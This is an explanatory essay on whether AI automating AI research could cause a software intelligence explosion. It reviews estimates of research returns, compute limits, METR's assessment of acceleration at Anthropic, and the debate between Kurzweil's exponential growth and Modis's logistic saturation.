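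Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the feedback in AI software could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. Later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues report, cover three subfields of AI research. The central values of the returns ratio lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one excludes a ratio below 1.

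Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield. This measure misses progress that came from neighbouring fields and leaves out computing power, which grew rapidly in the same years. Some software improvements work well only with a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind most language models, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Crediting such gains entirely to researchers makes the returns ratio too high.

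The average estimate of λ across the three subfields is 1.40. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas duplicated work should make output less than double. Growing computing power could explain the discrepancy, as could researchers helping each other more than Jones's model assumes.

The estimates could also be too low, because most of them ignore improvements made after the main stage of training, such as better tools for a finished model. They also measure how efficiently developers can train an AI system, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the system runs, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both. Cunningham and colleagues assume a ratio of about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The evidence therefore doesn't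 settle whether AI research is above the threshold, though most central estimates are.

### Computing power and other limits

Testing ideas in AI research takes computing power. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. If millions of AI researchers shared the computers that a few thousand people use now, many might just be waiting for results.

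Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace experimental computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Their results depend on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments do have to grow this way, an explosion through software alone appears impossible. More efficient software would not remove the bottleneck by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion, and the experiments would still have to grow with those runs.

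Chan and colleagues think the question is open. Tests on small models may be a poor guide to what works on the largest ones. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and a large AI workforce might find better ways to do this.

Better software may also help little without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues show how by comparing two formulas for AI capability. The usual one multiplies software efficiency, A, by training compute, T. The pessimistic one multiplies T by whichever of A and T is smaller. If T is 10 and A rises from 100 to 1,000, capability rises tenfold under the usual formula and not at all under the pessimistic one. They cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that software efficiency has indeed improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. But developers may have found methods that suit large runs because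 they expected computing power to keep growing, and they might look for different methods if it stopped.

Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some leading models, which sets a minimum generation time unless developers find a way around it. Eth and Davidson think workarounds exist for both slow training and costly experiments. For example, a company could keep improving a model after its main training, or use efficiency gains to shorten the next training run. Nobody knows how much these workarounds can help.

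Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also points out that researchers can't do all their work in parallel. The usual model's estimate of the effect of millions of extra researchers is based on periods when their number grew far more slowly. If λ falls as the workforce grows, the returns ratio falls with it, and a loop that starts above the threshold could end up below it.

Data could be another limit. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, AI systems increasingly learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research often allows similar checks, but a biology experiment may take weeks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration is more likely in "narrow" abilities, which include improving AI software, than in the broad abilities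 that most of the economy needs. In that case, software efficiency could take off without a takeoff in world output.

If limited computing power does hold software back, AI could help produce more computing power. Davidson and colleagues model a network of research fields that help one another and an economy that spends part of its growing output on research. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates a chance of about 50% that software feedback could sustain acceleration by itself. Its estimate is 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for AI that helps build more chips.

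These wider loops are stronger but slower, since new chip factories take years to build. Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating research alone might not transform economic growth, but that fully automating production would under a wide range of assumptions.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Engineers' output is the easiest measure of progress to collect and perhaps the least informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but more code does not mean proportionally more progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a survey of Anthropic staff who reported about fourfold gains from Claude Mythos Preview. People may be bad at judging their own productivity gains, as a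 2025 experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

A gain in researchers' productivity produces a smaller gain in overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that speeding up research labour about fivefold would be enough. If progress rises as a power of research labour, the exponent is about 0.19 on Anthropic's figures and 0.43 on Redwood's. In effect, they disagree about how severely computing power already limits progress.

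Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself today, while people still do much of the work. They use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a returns ratio of 1, research effort has to double to double efficiency, so the loop sustains itself only if each added point raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if the reported fourfold gain is real and all of it came from those 16 points, each point raised research effort by about 9%, less than the 15% needed.

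They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet speeding itself up, but the margin is small. They assume that software efficiency triples every year, while one of the estimates they list is tenfold. Changing only that assumption to tenfold lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to meet it. But they also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. With a twofold gain, each point would add only 4%, which is below both thresholds.

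More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

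METR's central estimate, a 1.8-fold effect, requires AI to multiply research labour by about 4 on Redwood's figures and about 23 on Anthropic's. The estimate is therefore easier to reconcile with Redwood's view that labour matters a lot, but it is too uncertain to settle the question. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

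Some commentators already see the beginning of a takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

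A doubled pace fits the early stage of a takeoff, but it also fits a single jump to a faster exponential. Anthropic's computing power was still growing during the period METR studied, so the measurements can't show whether progress would keep accelerating if that growth stopped.

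## The case for unbounded exponential growth

If AI has already doubled the pace of AI research, progress could continue at the new pace. Someone who expects exponential growth to last has to explain why the growth rate will neither fall as methods run out nor keep rising. Kurzweil argues that new technologies replace exhausted ones in time to keep growth going. Economists usually explain steady growth by the rising number of researchers.

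### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil named his law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, presents it as an argument about evolution, which for him includes both living things and technology:

1. Each stage of evolution produces better methods, which speed up the next stage. Engineers, for example, use computers to design faster computers.
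2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. Any single approach, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve and eventually exhausts its potential.
4. A new paradigm then takes over, and growth continues.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of how much computing speed $1,000 could buy, based on 49 machines from the twentieth century. They belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019.

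His simplest equations, in which knowledge and computing power drive each other, give an ordinary exponential. To get a double exponential, he assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially. He then makes an algebra mistake, and his printed solution is a constant raised to a multiple of t², whose growth rate rises by only a fixed amount each year. His assumptions imply a true double exponential, which is also the kind of formula he fits to the data.

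Under that formula, computing speed per dollar doubles about every 14 months in 2000 and every 11 months by 2023. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that speed per dollar has risen 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939, or about 56 doublings in 85 years. Growth from the old formula's value for 2000 to his latest figure works out to one doubling about every 16 months. The two sources may count calculations differently, but on Kurzweil's own numbers, growth since 2000 has been no faster than it was in 2000.

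### A worked cascade

Suppose each new technology has ten times the ceiling of the one before: 10, then 100, then 1,000 and so on. Each grows 100-fold per decade at first, and reaches half its ceiling ten years after the previous one did. In year 15, the technology with a ceiling of 10 has reached 9.1 and is levelling off. The next, with a ceiling of 100, is also at 9.1 and is about to overtake it. From year 20 on, their combined output stays within about 6% of an exponential that grows tenfold every ten years.

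The table shows combined output for this chain and two others that start the same way. In one, each gap between technologies is twice as long as the last. In the other, nobody finds a successor to the technology with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Gap always 10 years | Gap doubles each time | Chain ends at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 71 | 60 | 70 |
| 30 | 719 | 119 | 609 |
| 40 | 7,201 | 610 | 1,100 |
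| 60 | 720,000 | 1,111 | 1,110 |
| 80 | 72 million | 6,110 | 1,110 |

With tenfold steps, growth stays exponential only if the average gap between them stays the same. If every gap is twice as long as the last, output grows roughly as t^3.3, which is slower than any exponential. If every gap is half as long as the last, infinitely many technologies have to arrive in a finite time, and output heads for a singularity. A bigger step can make up for a longer gap. To keep growth at tenfold per decade, a technology that takes 20 years to arrive has to raise the ceiling 100-fold.

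A single delay does less damage, because growth pauses and then resumes at its old average rate. The slow periods between S-curves that Modis (2011) points to in *There Will Be No Singularity* therefore do not by themselves refute Kurzweil. But it is hard to tell a pause from the end of growth while it is happening. In year 60, the chain with doubling gaps is almost identical to the chain that has ended, although the first is about to grow tenfold.

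### Whether there is always a successor

Kurzweil counts four successful handovers from one computing technology to the next. He attributes them to the "relatively unbounded" resources behind technological evolution, because each stage supplies better tools, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep producing new options. This explains well why people keep looking for successors, but it does not show that one will always exist or that the gaps between them will stay short enough to sustain exponential growth.

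The next change of paradigm hasn't gone as he predicted. In 2001 he thought it obvious that three-dimensional computing would come after Moore's law, and he considered carbon nanotubes a promising way to build it. His recent summary still lists integrated circuits as the latest technology in the series. Growth continued mostly because engineers kept improving an existing paradigm. If graphics processors or stacked memory chips counted as a new paradigm, almost any large improvement would too, and the claim that a new paradigm always follows would be very hard to test.

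Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, similarly worried that such trends come from connecting arbitrarily chosen milestones and paradigm shifts. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines to the graph only makes the cascade of S-curves clearer, and that no calculator from around 1901 could compete with a computer from 2001. This defends the overall trend well, but it doesn't explain where one paradigm ends and the next begins.

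Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a rule of thumb for trends whose causes are entirely unknown: the median guess for how much longer such a trend will last is the time since it last changed. Kurzweil describes the growth of computing as smooth and steady for 85 years, so the rule gives even odds that it will change shape within the next 85. This supports extrapolating the trend for a decade or two, but not indefinitely.

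### Whether computing stands for all technology

Kurzweil's law is supposed to apply to technology in general. In 2001 he estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. (Smooth doubling every decade gives nearly 15,000, but he also expected the acceleration to increase.)

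In a recent summary, Kurzweil predicts 175 years of progress in the next ten. If the rate of progress doubled once per decade, ten years would bring only about 14 years' worth. To reach 175, the rate would have to double about every 19 months, which is close to the average doubling time of computing speed per dollar. So he now appears to be using computing as his measure of progress.

Other things have improved much more slowly than computers. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives the example of medicine, where each doubling of computing power can help people find drugs and evaluate treatments, but health improves at a rate closer to that of money in a savings account than to Moore's law. It may still improve exponentially, but with a doubling time many times longer than that of computing power.

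Economic data suggest the same thing. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, notes that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant for decades, because people have bought more computing about as fast as its price has fallen. If this share is 5% and computing use grows by 30% a year, computing adds only about 1.5 percentage points to economic growth. If demand grew faster than prices fell, computing's share would rise and could eventually make up most of the economy. Quiggin thinks it slightly more likely at present that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others mostly unaffected.

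To show acceleration outside computing, Kurzweil uses lists of milestones from the Big Bang to the internet and measures how the gaps between them shrink. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that the data came from two of his own articles and that Kurzweil had not checked them. Kurzweil claimed 15 independent sources, but according to Modis, one was an average of 13 of the others, another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and only one covered the whole period with its own dates. Sandberg adds that people remember recent events better and find them more dramatic, so milestones would seem to cluster near the present even if progress were steady.

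Modis also doubts the double exponential in computing. Kurzweil finds it only when he divides performance by price. If performance rises along one S-curve while price falls along another, their ratio can look like a double exponential for a while without continuing as one.

### The supposed knee of the curve

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, writes that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", the point where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and, soon afterwards, explosive. An exponential has no such point, because it grows by the same percentage every year.

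The apparent knee comes from the scale of the graph. If a quantity doubles every year, a graph of its first ten years looks flat until about year 7 and then shoots up. On a graph of its first twenty years, those ten years all look flat, and the knee has moved to about year 17. Modis shows this with four plots of one exponential, whose knee moves from time 70 to time 7 as he stretches the vertical axis. On a logarithmic plot, such as METR's graph of AI time horizons, the knee disappears. Kevin Kelly, in an essay on his site The Technium, concludes that an exponential will always seem about to explode "just about now".

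Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answers that by "singularity" he means something like the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than a point of infinity. This defends his use of the word, but it doesn't show that the curve has a knee, a particular point where growth takes off.

An exponential can still pass a threshold that matters for reasons outside the curve itself. In Kurzweil's example, a man leaves home when lily pads cover less than 1% of his lake. He returns a few weeks later, after seven doublings, to find the lake covered and his fish dead. The last good moment to act depended on the size of the lake. That size also limits the growth, so the lily pads cannot double again once they cover the lake.

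### Cities that have to keep innovating

Bettencourt, Lobo, the physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues (2007) modelled a chain of innovations that has to speed up to keep growth going. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, they compared cities of different sizes and found that many quantities are proportional to N^β, where N is the population. In the United States, β is 1.27 for new patents, 1.12 for total wages and 0.77 for petrol stations. A city twice the size of another therefore has about 2.4 times as many new patents and 2.2 times the total wages, but only 1.7 times as many petrol stations.

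In the model, a city's resources are Y₀N^β. Maintaining each resident costs R per year, and adding a new one costs E. Whatever the city does not spend on maintenance goes into growth:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

With β below 1, maintenance eventually takes up all the resources, and the population levels off in an S-curve. With β equal to 1, resources and maintenance are both proportional to population, and growth is exponential. With β above 1, as for wages and patents, resources per person rise with city size. If a city can cover its maintenance, its population then grows toward infinity in a finite time, typically a few decades for a large city.

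Before then, resources run short and the city collapses unless a major innovation starts a new cycle. The collapse reinforces itself because, with β above 1, resources per person fall as the population falls. West, in Centre for Liveable Cities' *Growth, Innovation, Economies of Scale and the Pace of Life*, describes such an innovation as resetting the clock and gives iron, the Industrial Revolution and computers as examples.

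The time available for each cycle is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so it shrinks as the city grows. For New York, Bettencourt and colleagues found successively shorter growth spurts, consistent with β = 1.09. At that value, a tenfold increase in population shortens the next cycle by only 19%. But if every cycle multiplies the population by ten and the first lasts 30 years, infinitely many cycles fit into about 160 years. Innovation therefore postpones the singularity but does not remove it, and eventually people would have to make major innovations faster than anyone can.

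In the model, a steady supply of new technologies is not always enough to sustain growth. One new technology every ten years sustained growth in the worked cascade, but a city with β above 1 would need them at ever shorter intervals. The evidence is limited because the values of β mostly come from comparing different cities at about the same date, and a single city may not follow the same curve as it grows.

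### Exponential growth from rising research effort

Economists can explain steady growth without assuming that new technologies arrive on schedule. They divide the growth rate into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever. Most growth models of the 2010s assumed constant research productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption and found research productivity falling in every case it examined.

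In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated the effective number of US researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the wages of highly educated workers. This number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while US productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate of decline, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant, as The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported.

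The 18-fold fall in research productivity under Moore's law also comes from this study and amounts to about 6.8% a year. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds, and it fell in more than 85% of the firms sampled. The exact figures depend on how research is measured. An earlier draft, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, put the fall for chips at more than 25-fold. But the decline itself seems well established, and Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further evidence for it from other studies.

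Bloom and colleagues also tested an idea close to Kurzweil's cascade, that research gets harder within each technology but people sustain growth by inventing new ones, from steam power to electricity to semiconductors. In that case, research productivity could fall in every industry but stay constant for the economy as a whole. The 41-fold fall is for the whole economy, so it counts against this idea. New technologies did arrive, but sustaining growth took more and more research.

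*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that technology can keep growing exponentially even as ideas get harder to find. In Jones's equation for idea production, if the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, technology settles into exponential growth at that rate multiplied by the returns ratio. If technology temporarily grows faster, the easy ideas run out sooner and growth slows again. If it grows more slowly, the increasing number of researchers speeds it back up. For chips, a returns ratio of about 5 and research growth of 6.8% a year give 34% annual growth, close to the 35% a year at which chip density grew.

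This argument explains why the growth rate neither rises nor falls, which makes it stronger than Kurzweil's. But it depends on research effort growing exponentially. If research effort doubles every 13 years, it grows about 200-fold in a century, and human population growth can't supply that. If the number of researchers stopped rising, technology would still improve without limit, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

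AI could supply the missing researchers. If their number grew at a constant rate because companies kept buying more computers, growth could remain exponential. If better AI also increased their number, the feedback described in the previous section would begin. With fixed computing power, growth would then be exponential only if the returns ratio were exactly 1.

### Why exact exponential growth is a special case

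The same problem arises whenever a quantity drives its own growth. Growth is exponential only if the growth exponent r is exactly 1, just as the city model requires β = 1, and there is usually no reason for the exponent to have that value. Sandberg notes that even slight economies of scale tend to produce faster-than-exponential growth. The comment in Equitable Growth makes the related point that exponential models should not always be the default just because they are easy to write down.

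However, a small departure of r from 1 can take a very long time to matter. If growth starts at 2% a year, then after a century a quantity with r = 0.9 has grown 6.2-fold, one with r = 1 has grown 7.4-fold and one with r = 1.1 has grown 9.3-fold. After 500 years, the first has grown about 1,000-fold and the second about 22,000-fold, while the third has reached its singularity. A forecaster can therefore reasonably use an exponential to look several decades ahead without believing that growth is exactly exponential.

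### Resources in an expanding region of space

Over much longer periods, exponential growth in the use of matter and energy conflicts with physics. Since nothing travels faster than light, the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most as the cube of time. Doubling that volume means increasing its radius by 26%, which takes 260 years after 1,000 years of expansion and 2,600 years after 10,000. By contrast, an economy growing at 2% a year doubles every 35 years.

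Using resources more efficiently would sustain exponential growth only for a time. If a one-kilogram device a metre in size started with a single bit and its storage grew by 2% a year, it would reach its physical limit of about 10^43 bits after about 5,000 years. At 35% a year, the rate of Moore's law, it would take under 300 years.

Sandberg points out that the value people get from knowledge or culture may not depend so strongly on resources, so it could perhaps keep growing after the amount of stored information stops growing. Kurzweil accepts that growth in computing has a limit. He expects limits on how much intelligence matter and energy can support to become an issue within a couple of centuries, but not in this one. He therefore forecasts exponential or faster growth up to a very high ceiling.

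## The case for logistic saturation

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a business forecaster, agrees with Kurzweil that growth in computing will end in an S-curve, but rejects Kurzweil's very high ceiling. He argues that any trend that already looks explosive can grow only about another tenfold, which would be far too little for a singularity.

### Modis's argument

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives the fullest version, which comes down to four premises:

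1. Anything that multiplies and competes for a limited resource grows at a rate proportional both to the growth it has already achieved and to the growth that remains. This produces a logistic curve.
2. Every real exponential is therefore the early part of a logistic.
3. A trend that people still cannot tell from an exponential has reached at most about 13% of its ceiling.
4. A trend that already has serious effects on society has reached at least about 10% of its ceiling.

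If all four are true, a trend that looks exponential and explosive today can grow only seven to ten times larger. Modis wrote in 2011 that he could think of no growth process that would be alarming with so little growth left.

*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) also sets out when a logistic is appropriate. Modis, who estimates that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 S-curves by then, asks for a well-defined "species" that can multiply, stays much the same over time and competes for a limited niche. He therefore thinks an S-curve suits the history of the Soviet Union better than that of the United States, because the Soviet mix of peoples hardly changed while immigrants kept changing the American one. Computing seems closer to the American case, since engineers have replaced relays with vacuum tubes and then with transistors. A single technology, such as the vacuum tube, is a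 much better candidate for a logistic.

Modis also accepts an S-curve if it closely fits data from a large part of the curve. But that doesn't help with a trend that still looks exponential, because its data come only from the early part.

The second premise is plausible if it means only that real growth eventually slows. The 13% figure also assumes a true logistic, which begins to slow from the start. The S-curves that Sandberg and colleagues constructed stay purely exponential up to half the ceiling, so such a trend could have only a factor of two left to grow without having slowed.

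### The factor of seven

Modis compares a logistic with the exponential that it resembles in the distant past. Let M be the ceiling, a the steepness of the curve and t₀ the date of its midpoint, and write u for e^(a(t − t₀)). Then

exponential = Mu

logistic = Mu/(1 + u)

The exponential is 1 + u times as large as the logistic, so u is also the gap between them as a fraction of the logistic. Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of 15%. With u = 0.15, the logistic is at 0.15/1.15, or 13%, of its ceiling. The ceiling is then 7.7 times the present level, which Modis gives as "about 7 times". Other choices of the noticeable gap give quite different answers:

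| Gap that people would notice | Position of the logistic | Ceiling relative to present level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% of ceiling | 101 times |
| 5% | 4.8% | 21 times |
| 15% | 13% | 7.7 times |
| 50% | 33% | 3 times |

The calculation gives a minimum for the remaining growth. If nobody can see a gap yet, the trend could be at 12% of its ceiling or at a billionth of it. Modis accepts this, and writes that "at least a 7-fold increase" remains. The case for a nearby ceiling therefore depends entirely on the fourth premise.

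The gap between the exponential and the logistic also takes longer to appear in practice, because forecasters fit their exponential to the data they have. In Modis's example, total US oil production since 1859, an exponential fits about as well as a logistic until 1951. By then the total had reached around 20% of its ceiling, so it could grow only to about five times its 1951 level.

### Whether large effects mean a nearby ceiling

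Modis supports the fourth premise with an analogy to infant mortality. A tree seedling below 10% of its final height can be eaten by rabbits or stepped on, and he thinks a growth process below 10% of its potential cannot matter much to society.

But whether a rabbit can eat a seedling depends on how tall the seedling is compared with the rabbit. A sequoia that will grow to 80 metres is already out of a rabbit's reach at one metre, little more than 1% of its final height. The percentage also depends on what one measures. A tree at a tenth of its final height has about a thousandth of its final volume if it keeps the same shape, so the rule cannot hold for both height and volume. Similarly, the social effects of a technology depend on what it can do, and nothing in the argument links that to the technology's eventual limit.

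Modis's historical cases do not support a firm 10% limit either. He suggests that US oil production became explosive in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses, but by his own figures production was then at 7% of its ceiling. In 2006, Modis had put the threshold between 3% and 28% and allowed for up to a hundredfold further growth.

The lowest of those figures, 3%, was for Moore's law. Gordon Moore had expected about five more doublings, which would multiply transistor counts by 32. By 2012 he expected three more, so Modis raised the figure to 12.5%. Both percentages are based on the assumption that the doublings will end soon, so they can't be used as evidence for it.

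In another example, Modis fits a logistic to world population since the time of Christ and gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people. He warns that this could be wrong by 75% in either direction. If it were right, the six billion people alive in 2000 would be about 0.3% of the ceiling, and they had already transformed the planet. (Modis gives the position as 23%, which does not match his own ceiling.)

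Computing is probably the clearest counterexample to the 10% rule. In a reply printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil says that computing speed per dollar has improved several billion-fold since he was an undergraduate in the 1960s. Banks, armies and the space programme already depended on computers then, so the rule would have allowed less than a tenfold improvement. Modis could answer that each generation of hardware had its own S-curve, but then the rule would limit only the current generation, and Kurzweil expects another to replace it.

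### S-curves inside a larger S-curve

In response to Kurzweil's cascade of technologies, Modis argues that successive S-curves add up to a larger "envelope" S-curve, which also levels off. He gives two published examples. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves.

Both examples have an obvious limit, since there are only so many stable elements and Italy has room for only so many railways. They show that a cascade can level off, but technology as a whole may have no comparable limit, or a far higher one.

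Modis also uses how long the smaller curves last to estimate how far the larger one has progressed. In his model, the smaller curves are longest around the middle of the larger curve and shorter towards both ends. When they have shrunk to 41% of their greatest length, the larger curve is 80% complete, and at 30% it is about 87% complete. He gives the example of a worker who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as before. The worker could conclude that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted.

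Kurzweil would interpret the same boxes as a sign of acceleration. In the city model by Bettencourt and colleagues, shortening cycles likewise mean that growth is heading for a singularity. Modis needs separate evidence that the total gain per cycle is shrinking, because shortening cycles alone fit both a takeoff and saturation.

He applied the method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone longest without a successor, so he placed it at the midpoint and expected the process to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10, released in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP, so XP had looked like the midpoint only because his analysis stopped in 2012.

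Modis also expects ceilings because society restrains runaway trends, often without planning to. From the mid-1920s, annual US road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000 people for about sixty years, although the number of cars kept growing. Kurzweil calls such cases irrelevant because they don't involve information technology. A better objection may be that people try to reduce road deaths, whereas they pay for more computing. Modis expects people to eventually stop wanting more computing, as they stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators.

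### Opposite curves through the same milestones

Modis and Kurzweil also disagree about the history of the universe, although they use largely the same list of events. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined 302 milestones from 13 sources, and grouped them into 28 clusters that run from the Big Bang to the internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, which gives

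complexity added = constant / time until the next milestone

So he never measured complexity directly. The "complexity" in his graphs is the inverse of the gap between two dates.

He fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's place in the list instead of its date. In the exponential version, each gap is a little less than half as long as the one before. In the logistic version, the gaps stop shrinking in the 1990s and then grow. The logistic fitted slightly better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, but Modis later called the quality of the fit a weak argument. He gave more weight to the forecasts, using the internet in 1995 as the latest milestone:

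| | Next milestone | The one after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2009 | 2015 | one every six days by 2022 |
| Logistic | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 |

Kurzweil saw the shrinking gaps as evidence that acceleration would continue. The *Washington Monthly* (2005) objected that his chart stopped about 30 years earlier. Extended to 2005, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart.

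Modis's exponential has a vertical asymptote when plotted against the calendar, because gaps that shrink by a constant factor have a finite sum. Korotayev, in *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, found nearly the same curve in Kurzweil's version of the list. His formula is

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − year)

Modis's exponential, rewritten in this form, has a constant of about 1.9 instead of 2.054 and a singularity some years earlier. Korotayev (2017) reports that the hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data, compared with 28% for an exponential in calendar time. The calendar-time exponential is a different curve from Modis's, so this result is not evidence against Modis's curve.

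Korotayev (2022) thinks the singular date more likely marks an inflection point, after which change will slow down, than a point at which milestones become infinitely frequent. The same list has therefore led one author to expect a singularity, another a slowdown from the 1990s, and a third a slowdown from the late 2020s. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise notes that one could interpret Modis's data either as the first half of a logistic curve or as the approach to a singularity.

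Modis concedes that the bias towards recent events, which Sandberg also describes, could by itself produce the exponential pattern. When someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He still used the symmetry of his logistic curve to infer that the universe is about halfway through its life. His 28 dates are weak evidence for that conclusion because they were chosen mostly for their importance to people.

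Later events have given the logistic only modest support. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which appeared. He still expected the next one around 2033. But in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic had predicted. He now expects the next one in about 2050 and thinks it will add less complexity than AI.

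The 2026 version uses a shorter list of 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire. The last five gaps between milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The evidence for a slowdown is essentially that the last two gaps did not shrink as quickly as the earlier ones. This depends on a few choices about which milestones to count and how to date them.

### How the 2012 forecasts turned out

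Modis's forecasts for particular technologies and for the economy are easier to check, because they concern quantities that people measure every year.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US economic output | Growth slows progressively from 2013 | About 2.5% a year from 2013 to 2024, up from under 2% in the previous decade |
| Transistors per chip | Less than an eightfold increase left, levelling off by the late 2020s | Roughly a 32-fold increase by 2022 |
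| Internet use in the US | Ceiling of 72% already reached | About 92% |
| Internet use outside the US and EU | Ceiling of 33% within ten years | Well over half |

Modis found that a logistic fitted past US output about three times as well as an exponential. He put the midpoint around 2013, so the amount added each year should have shrunk afterwards. According to the US national accounts, however, the economy added more in 2023 and in 2024, after inflation, than in 2013. The decade before 2013 included a deep recession, so the faster growth since then is not strong evidence of acceleration, but growth has not steadily slowed either. The logistic could fit the earlier data better because the growth rate had fallen since the middle of the twentieth century, which can happen without a ceiling on output.

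Modis's forecast was further off for transistors. Thorstad's figure of a 33 million-fold rise on the best chips between 1972 and 2022 is equivalent to a doubling every two years. Modis agreed that counts had kept to that pace until 2012, so they must have roughly kept to it for the next ten years too. As evidence of a slowdown, he pointed to Intel's Poulson processor, which had 3.1 billion transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion, and even one of its two pieces of silicon has more than 30 times as many as Poulson. The late 2020s aren't over, but counts have already passed the level at which he expected them to stop.

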